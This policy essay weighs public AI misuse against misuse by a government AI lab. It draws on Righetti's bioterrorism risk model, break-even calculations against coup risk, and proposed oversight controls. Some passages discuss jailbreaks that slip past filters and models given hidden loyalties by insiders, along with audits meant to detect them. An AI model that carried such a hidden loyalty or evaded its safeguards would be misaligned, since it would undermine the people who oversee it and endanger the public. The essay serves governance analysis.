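The formula N × t × s × h allows a rough comparison between misuse by the public and misuse by people inside a lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public model has one billion users and that one in ten million of them, or 100 people, wants to cause mass harm. If safeguards stop 99% of them, one gets dangerous help. A government lab might have 5,000 insiders who use the model without safeguards. If one in 10,000 is malicious, the expected number who get dangerous help is 0.5, half as many as with public access.

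Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to change which arrangement looks safer.

| Change to the assumptions | Attackers with help, public model | Attackers with help, government lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards stop 99.9% of attackers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Looser vetting admits one malicious insider in 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| The lab serves 50,000 people | 1 | 5 |
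| One user in a million seeks mass harm | 10 | 0.5 |

If the other starting numbers stay the same, the two arrangements carry equal risk when safeguards stop 99.5% of attackers. Anthropic's filters came very close to that level in its browser test, flagging 99.3% of attempts, though determined attackers might get past them more often.

The example is unfair to the lab because it assumes vetted insiders are 1,000 times as likely to be malicious as ordinary users. That is plausible only if malice means something milder for insiders, such as selling hacking tools or spying on an ex-wife. If insiders were as likely as anyone else to want mass harm, the lab's figure would be 0.0005. The example also ignores the company's own staff, who can misuse a model whether or not the public has it.

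Other omissions favour the lab. The 0.5 includes only people who break the rules on their own, not agencies or political leaders. The example also assumes that the 100 would-be attackers have no alternative, although they could switch to an open-weight model. It does not measure how much harm anyone does with the help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for biological attacks, but analyses only the chance of success and does not quantify how often people attack or how many die.

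### Righetti's model of a lone bioterrorist

One serious attempt to estimate every term covers a single narrow danger. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that one person or a group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model leaves out larger groups, states, and diseases such as anthrax that rarely spread between people.

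It multiplies six inputs:

1. The number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment, roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
2. The share who could make a known virus about as difficult as influenza in a working laboratory.
3. The share of those who could also get past practical obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police.
4. The share who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that the released virus takes off.
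6. The number of deaths if it does.

Righetti based these estimates on sources of very different quality. American degree statistics helped to work out how large the groups are. There is almost no direct evidence on the share who would try, so Righetti compared bioterrorism with other rare violence, including attempts to assassinate US presidents, and used a survey of experts.

Of the about 150,000 people who have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money, 20%, or 30,000, could make the virus. About 65% of those, or 19,500, could also manage the practical side. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the chance of an attempt is about 0.6% a year. A virus takes off 20% of the time, so the chance of an epidemic from this group is 0.12% a year.

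Righetti then assumed a future AI model that, in a laboratory trial, raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza from 1% to 11%. The model also helps them write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti doubled the biologists' success rate too, and doubled the share of everyone else who would try, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work.

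| Group | People | Could make the virus | Would try, per million a year | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.23% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| All | 220 million | | | 0.16% → 1.13% |

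The last column multiplies Righetti's central values, using a 26% chance of managing the practical side for the two larger groups. Righetti instead gave each input a range, ran 100,000 simulations, and got a 0.15% chance of an epidemic without AI and about 1.0% with it. In the central case, an epidemic that takes off kills 2.5 million people. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti valued the 12,000 added by AI at about $100 billion. These annual figures are medians from the simulations, so they don't equal the chance of an epidemic times 2.5 million. The 90% range with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths.

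AI also changes who poses most of the risk. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk in the table without AI, but with AI about 60% comes from graduates who lack that training. Most of these graduates would not be on a government lab's list of users, so in this model restriction would exclude most of the group that poses the most risk. It would do much less about an expert who works in biodefence and gets access through the job.

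The scenario is hypothetical. Mid-2025 models produced far less than a ten-point gain in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models released since.

### What the reviewers disputed

Six subject experts and five top forecasters went through the model and made their own estimates. In these, AI raised the median risk from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000, an increase in deaths half as large as in Righetti's estimate. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which probably moved their estimates closer to Righetti's. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

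Their written comments explain some of the gap. One did not see AI "solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another expected AI to have a stronger effect on biological threats than most people do. Four thought that technical graduates were less likely to turn to terrorism, partly because they earn more, and two thought they were more likely to. One pointed out that a virus still has to be made into a weapon, and that state programmes had to work hard to keep their pathogens stable.

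The dispute over motives is the hardest to settle, because no test of a model can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti found that this number strongly affects expected deaths. If 10% of science graduates could make the virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year and their skills did not improve, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. Both changes together would push expected deaths above 100,000.

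All these figures assume no new safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, safeguards and compulsory DNA screening brought the experts' estimate almost back to its starting level. If safeguards stopped 90% of the added harm in Righetti's scenario, closing public access could prevent at most 1,200 deaths a year. If they stopped 99%, it could prevent at most 120. Righetti favoured targeted measures over drastic ones, comparing this approach to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

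### A break-even test

Righetti's model has no state in it. Adding one requires a comparison between two changes:

**Yearly risk of public catastrophe removed × its harm > yearly risk of state catastrophe added × its harm**

Restriction reduces overall misuse risk only if it removes more risk than it adds. In Righetti's scenario, the risk removed is between 120 and 12,000 deaths a year, depending on the safeguards.

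The evidence for the right side is much weaker. It starts with Davidson's guess of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years. If the annual risk p were constant, the chance of no coup in that time would be (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.9, so p would be about 0.35%. This is only an average, because the risk would vary greatly over the 30 years.

The right side of the test should include only the change in risk that restriction causes, not the full 0.35%, because some of that risk would exist without a government lab. A lab that doubled the risk would add 0.35 percentage points a year, and one that raised it by a tenth would add 0.035 points.

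Nobody has a good figure for the harm of a coup, so the table uses the test to find how bad a coup would have to be for the risk added to equal the risk removed. It gives the answer in deaths, or in whatever someone considers equally bad.

| Deaths a year that restriction prevents | Lab adds 0.35 points of coup risk | Lab adds 0.035 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (no safeguards on the public model) | 3.4 million | 34 million |
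| 1,200 (safeguards stop 90%) | 340,000 | 3.4 million |
| 120 (safeguards stop 99%) | 34,000 | 340,000 |

Restriction passes the test for anyone who thinks a coup would be less bad than the number of deaths in the relevant cell. The United States has about 340 million people, so 3.4 million deaths is one American in 100, and 34,000 is one in 10,000. Someone who would accept a one in 1,000 risk of dying to avoid living under a dictator should reject restriction in the bottom left cell and accept it in the top row. In two other cells, the harms on each side would be about equal for that person.

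The table covers one public danger and one state danger. A fuller version would add hacking to the risk removed, and unlawful surveillance and false debts to the risk added. The risk added could also be negative if a well-designed lab lowered the risk of a coup, as Davidson thinks possible. Restriction would then reduce the risk from both the public and the state.

### Harms that do not fit on one scale

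A common scale can hide a lot about the risks being compared, as a survey of 272 experts shows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks on one side of the comparison and the centralisation of power on the other. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for centralisation, according to the software vendor Airia. With cost-effective measures, the estimate for weapons fell to 12%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The estimate for centralisation also stayed above 10%.

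The survey defined catastrophe very broadly, so the two risks may be less equal than they look. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Righetti valued a life at about $8.75 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 11,400 deaths. A cyberattack that did just over $100 billion in damage could therefore count the same as an epidemic that killed just over a million people, which is almost 90 times as bad. The centralisation category also covers economic inequality, so the 18% is not an estimate of the risk of coups. The experts were also not comparing public access with a government lab.

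Even a better scale would have to account for who bears the harm. An epidemic can reach people in every country, and Righetti notes that poorer countries tend to lose a larger share of their income. State abuse falls mainly on people the government suspects or dislikes, and on foreigners who cannot vote it out. Adding up deaths treats these harms as interchangeable, but many people think a government wrongs its citizens more by abusing them than by failing to protect them from a criminal. MIT reports that the experts judged the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and AI developers and governments most responsible for preventing them. A government that ran its own lab would be both developer and regulator, and could also misuse the AI itself.

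Reversibility also matters. The epidemics in Righetti's historical sources lasted one to three years, and although the deaths were permanent, the societies recovered. The worry about coups, as AXRP put it, is that a small group could "lock in their power permanently". If a dictatorship did harm equal to 100,000 deaths a year, the total would reach the 3.4 million in the table after 34 years. Whether restriction passes the test would then depend on how long dictators with AI stay in power, which we can't estimate from history.

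An epidemic cannot stay hidden for long, even if its source does, but a model's secret loyalty or a classified watch list can. This secrecy affects the estimates as well as the harm. Companies find new cases of public misuse every few months, so some evidence against a wrong guess about t or s for public misuse will eventually appear, while a wrong guess about a secret lab could go uncorrected for decades.

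Finally, an average doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. If 100 attackers each year have a separate 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, one gets through on average, and almost never more than five. If they instead share a jailbreak that works in one year out of 100, the average is still one a year, but all 100 get through in the same year. Those 100 attacks could do far more than 100 times the harm of one, since they would overwhelm hospitals and police. Similarly, if one director controls a government lab's weights, filters and logs, a corrupt director defeats all the lab's controls at once, whereas a corrupt executive at one company leaves other companies' controls in place.

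### Assumptions that decide the answer

Two people can agree about how bad a coup would be and still reach opposite conclusions about the lab. Suppose both consider a coup as bad as three million deaths. The first thinks safeguards stop only half of the added harm from bioterrorism and that a lab would raise the risk of a coup by 0.035 percentage points, so restriction prevents 6,000 deaths a year and adds a coup risk equivalent to 1,050 expected deaths. The second thinks safeguards stop 99% of the added harm and that a lab would raise the risk by 0.35 points, so restriction prevents 120 deaths and adds the equivalent of 10,500. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the first sees a clear case for the lab and the second considers it reckless.

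| Question | Answer that favours a government lab | Answer that favours guarded public access |
|---|---|---|
| How well do public safeguards hold? | Determined attackers often get through | Very few do, and developers catch them quickly |
| What holds back would-be mass killers? | Lack of skill, which AI supplies | Lack of desire, which AI doesn't change much |
| How soon do open-weight models catch up? | After years | After months |
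| How much would a lab help leaders escape control? | Little, because courts, staff and soldiers remain | A lot, because AI would replace the people who refuse |
| How long would a state catastrophe last? | A few years | Possibly forever |

People disagree about how much a lack of skill has prevented attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI will let terrorists carry out attacks that only states could manage before. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum supports the argument well, because it had money and a wish to kill but turned to sarin after failing to make biological weapons. However, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely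 rare. If skill were the only obstacle, there should have been more of them. Lack of skill and lack of intent are probably both real obstacles, which is why Righetti's result depends so much on whether AI changes the two together.

Beliefs about the speed of AI progress have less obvious effects, because rapid progress raises the risk on both sides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the experts also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. The first forecast includes accidents and AI acting on its own, and the second includes authoritarian turns caused by ordinary politics, so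 neither can be used directly in the test.

Very fast AI progress probably raises the risk of state misuse more than the risk of bioterrorism, since a coup with few human helpers needs AI far beyond today's, while a bioterrorist might need only somewhat better models. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, at perhaps 50% within five years. Someone who thinks it is decades away can reasonably worry less about coups and more about bioterrorism.

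The time an open-weight model takes to catch up may matter most, because it limits how long restriction works. Suppose a government restricts a model that crosses Righetti's thresholds, and an unguarded open-weight model crosses them six months later. Even if the public alternative would have had no safeguards, restriction prevents about 6,000 expected deaths in those six months and almost none from this source afterward. If the lab adds 0.035 percentage points of coup risk a year and operates for ten years, it adds about 0.35 points. A coup as bad as 1.7 million deaths would then cancel the benefit, compared with 34 million if restriction had worked for the whole decade.

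## Which arrangements would reduce both kinds of misuse?

Many arrangements fall between the extremes of a public API and a government monopoly. The table lists arrangements from most open to most closed.

| Arrangement | Who can use the strongest model | Who could most easily misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Public API with safeguards | Everyone with filters, company staff often without | Outsiders who get past the filters; company insiders |
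| Public API plus an unfiltered version for vetted users | Everyone with filters, vetted organisations without | The same people, plus insiders and login thieves at the vetted organisations |
| Staged release | Defenders first, the public some months later | Insiders and login thieves at first, other outsiders later |
| Government access before anyone else | Agencies for some weeks, then partners, then the public | Agencies and political leaders at first, then as in a staged release |
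| Government lab that shares its model | Several agencies, Congress, the courts and vetted companies | Insiders at all of these bodies |
| Government lab for the executive branch alone | Agencies and contractors that the president's appointees choose | Political leaders, agencies and lab insiders |

Anyone who steals the weights can misuse the model under all six arrangements. Arrangements lower in the table generally give outsiders less access and officials a larger share of it, so the effect on total misuse depends on the controls that come with each one.

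### Controls inside a government lab

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes controls for a centralised project mainly to prevent accidents, but several would also limit misuse. One is a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to stop the project at set points. These could include the start of training, the end of the main training run, the first use of a model by the lab's own staff, and any later grant of access to new systems or data. At each point, a supermajority of the board would have to accept a safety case from the technical teams, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.

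The board would constrain agencies and political leaders because they would need its consent to, for example, connect a model to the FBI's surveillance data. It would do less to prevent misuse after granting access, because it would not see each search. The FBI had permission to hold the data it searched improperly.

A president could evade the board by choosing loyal members or leaving seats empty. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, lost its quorum after President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. If the law required the board's approval, the lab could not proceed while the board was empty, but if the board could only object, an empty board could not stop anything. Fixed terms would protect members only as far as the courts allow, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to limit the dismissal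 of officials.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants specialised internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risks but does not manage them. Auditors are most useful against insiders, provided they do not report to the people they are investigating. At Trenchant, the man stealing the hacking tools supervised the inquiry into the theft. Hastings-Woodhouse would send warnings about dangerous capabilities to the leadership, the auditors and the risk team, so no single manager could suppress them. One precedent is CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Alerting the president would not protect against misuse by the president, so the lab would also have to alert leaders of both parties in Congress.

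Staff who object to a use need a way to raise the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse's example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. The panel has to try to settle the dispute, and the employee can appeal. The AI project could let a representative argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and it could open the channel to contractors. Managers could still pick a panel that favors them or retaliate against the employee. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that retaliation has happened at agencies that formally forbid it.

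Legal protection for such staff is uncertain. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use dissent channels. Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but that is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help a scientist who suspects a colleague of making a pathogen, but it might not help an analyst who objects to lawful profiling of a million Americans. To protect the analyst, Congress would have to name disputed uses in the law as well.

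Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any technical employee halt a training run immediately, but requiring more senior approval for longer halts. A lab could apply the same rule to misuse by letting an auditor who saw a suspicious request suspend the account for an hour. Someone outside the user's chain of command would then decide whether to extend the suspension, so a malicious auditor could disrupt work only briefly.

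### Controls on the people at the top

Forethought concentrates on coups, so its controls apply more to directors and presidents. It recommends that the model's intended behaviour include following the law and refusing to help anyone get around security or plant a hidden loyalty in another model. These rules apply to generals as much as to junior analysts, and they take effect before an auditor could step in. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusals away, so Forethought wants information security strict enough to stop even senior executives from getting a version without guardrails. A lab could do this by requiring two institutions to approve any retraining, though a president who appoints the heads of both could get around the rule.

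Audits for hidden loyalties mainly constrain the head of the lab. The auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. A loyalty has to enter the model somehow, so the data and code may reveal one that tests of the model's behaviour miss. The head of the lab could evade the audit by showing the auditors an incomplete record. Forethought also wants projects to disclose how they use their computing power, and a training run missing from the record might show up there as unexplained use.

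Sharing the model with several independent bodies constrains leaders by giving their opponents equally good advice and help detecting tampering. It also adds insiders, though few if each body gets a small team. Five bodies with 100 users each would add 500 people to a lab with 5,000, raising insider risk by about a tenth if the new users were as likely to misuse the model as existing staff. Congress and the courts would need help with law, strategy and auditing, but not virology. The lab could undermine the arrangement by giving them an older model, so the law would have to entitle them to the same version as the executive branch.

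Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several providers, and wants no single person to be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If each provider has a 2% chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, a force with one provider has a 2% chance of being entirely compromised. With four independent providers of equal size, the chance that at least half the force is compromised falls to about 0.2%, but the chance that at least a quarter is compromised rises to about 8%.

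Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, so even a quarter of the force could be too much for one provider to supply. Buying from several providers therefore helps only if the rest of the force would fight back. Machines instructed to defend the constitution might do so more reliably than soldiers who wait to see which side is winning. A government lab that is the country's only developer cannot offer the protection of several providers.

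### Could a leader simply drop the controls?

Forethought objected to a single project because the checks on it would be a matter of policy, which a powerful project could abandon. Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the controls it recommends for any project.

The best defense of a government lab is that companies can drop their own rules too. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A lab with no domestic competitor could keep the same limits without that pressure, although fear of China might have the same effect. Competition between companies makes a hidden loyalty easier to expose, but it can also weaken safeguards against outsiders.

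Forethought also replies that one person cannot remove some controls, such as oversight by another branch of government. Others might keep a leader from ever seeing an opportunity to seize power. Judged by how hard they are for one person to remove, the board, the courts and outside suppliers are stronger safeguards than internal auditors and dissent panels, which a director could quickly reorganise.

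Congress could strengthen its control over the lab by funding it for only two years at a time. The president would then need a majority in Congress to keep the lab open, so opponents could close it without one. The Constitution already sets the same two-year limit on army funding. This method has a limit, however. After Section 702 lapsed, surveillance continued under existing court orders.

### Defenders first, the public later

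In a staged release, a company first gives its model to vetted organisations so they can repair their software, then sells a filtered version to everyone. Anthropic moved from the first stage, Project Glasswing, to the second, the public release of Fable 5, in nine weeks. Outsiders have no access while the vetted organisations make their repairs, and the company can still refuse to let the government use the model in a disputed way.

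*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that gated access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and diverts money and attention from repairs. The Trump administration proposed cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget by $700 million while tightening control over models.

The filters also give companies power. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users whenever a weaker model took over their request, except when it suspected distillation. Researchers objected to the secret downgrades, and Anthropic apologised and made them visible two days after the launch.

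The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and its remedy depends on the head start that a restriction gives defenders. Its forecast that an open version of Mythos would arrive within a year held up, at least for building exploits, since GLM-5.3 came close within five months. For hacking, this supports a short restriction combined with much more spending on repairs.

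A short restriction would help less in biology, where defences can take years to build, so a company would have to keep checking its users' identities and workplaces long after the first stage. Published criteria and an appeals process for rejected applicants would partly address the concern about gatekeepers, because a small laboratory could see why it was rejected when a large one was accepted.

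### Government access before release

The United States now has an arrangement that can give the government access to an AI model before defenders get it. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence.

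The 30 days could reduce outside misuse if agencies use them to find flaws and get them fixed. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate that work. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and the order doesn't require it to report the flaws it finds. The review can also delay defenders. If it delays them by the full 30 days, and a rival's open model arrives five months after the American one is ready, they lose a fifth of their head start.

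According to a leaked account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework places some limits on insiders: it restricts employees' access during the review, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several offices take part in the review, which makes abuse by one office harder, but the officials all work for the same president.

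Ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls, a stronger tool, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until 1 July. According to the Stimson Center, the controls followed a warning from Amazon to senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said at the time that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

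*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer, a free-market opponent of nationalisation, also called it a "de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Commentators at Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote in June that a compulsory permit would need a statutory basis, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block a permit without one. But a court can block a requirement only if someone challenges it, and OpenAI complied with a request.

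### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework around 1 August and has kept it secret. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) noted that the order classified the test and the threshold for covered models but not the framework itself. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. The framework covers certain models whose developers keep their code private, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). If so, it does not cover open-weight models, the easiest alternative for a criminal. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

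On 30 October, the White House's cyber office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page text of the AI testing framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November.

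Secrecy matters most for misuse by political leaders. Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but voters would have no way to find out if it did. Outsiders also don't know whether the framework lets companies share covered models with allied governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

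Officials can publish the rules while keeping the test secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public threshold for computing power or capability, alongside classified tests, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. The government can fairly argue that publishing the test would help developers and attackers game it, and that it may need to stop a dangerous model within days. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and Conner accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate.

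Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The June controls lasted 18 days. If the law had required a judge's approval after a week, the government would have had to justify them while they were still in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, which could also take the decision on covered models away from the NSA. Either change would reduce state misuse while largely preserving the government's power to act quickly against outsiders. Both would require legislation, which a president who benefits from the present arrangement could veto.

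### Widely owned companies under government rules

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Nick Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping development in companies and making them harder for any government to seize. People, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government would set safety rules, and could block dangerous products and vet technical staff to prevent espionage. It would also promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders. Spreading data centres across several countries would also make seizure harder.

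Against outsiders, this arrangement relies on the same government rules and company safeguards as public access does now. Its distinctive effect is that it would give influential people at home and abroad a financial reason to resist if a president tried to take over the company. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution designed specially for AGI. Secret government projects have a poor record of oversight. For example, Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project even as vice-president.

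A government can still pressure a company without owning it. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States controls its defence contractors through its purchases, security clearances, on-site officials and the Defense Production Act. Protection against seizure would not have stopped the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, because the exclusion took none of the company's property. Bostrom also thinks very fast progress might require unusually close ties between company and government, perhaps even a formal partnership. Closer ties would make the company less able to act as an independent check.

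Shares can also be widely owned while a few holders keep control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares and the rest had one vote each, their holders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes spread widely too, but suggests that some of the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders, which would leave insider abuse by a company's leaders largely unchecked.

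In the single-company version of the proposal, the government helps a chosen firm get far ahead, for example by limiting its competitors' access to chips. This would give a chief executive the same exclusive access that makes a government lab dangerous. Bostrom does not choose between the versions, but the one with several companies is better for preventing misuse, because each company could examine the others' models and refuse a disputed use. However, having more companies with data centres in more countries would give thieves more places to steal the weights.
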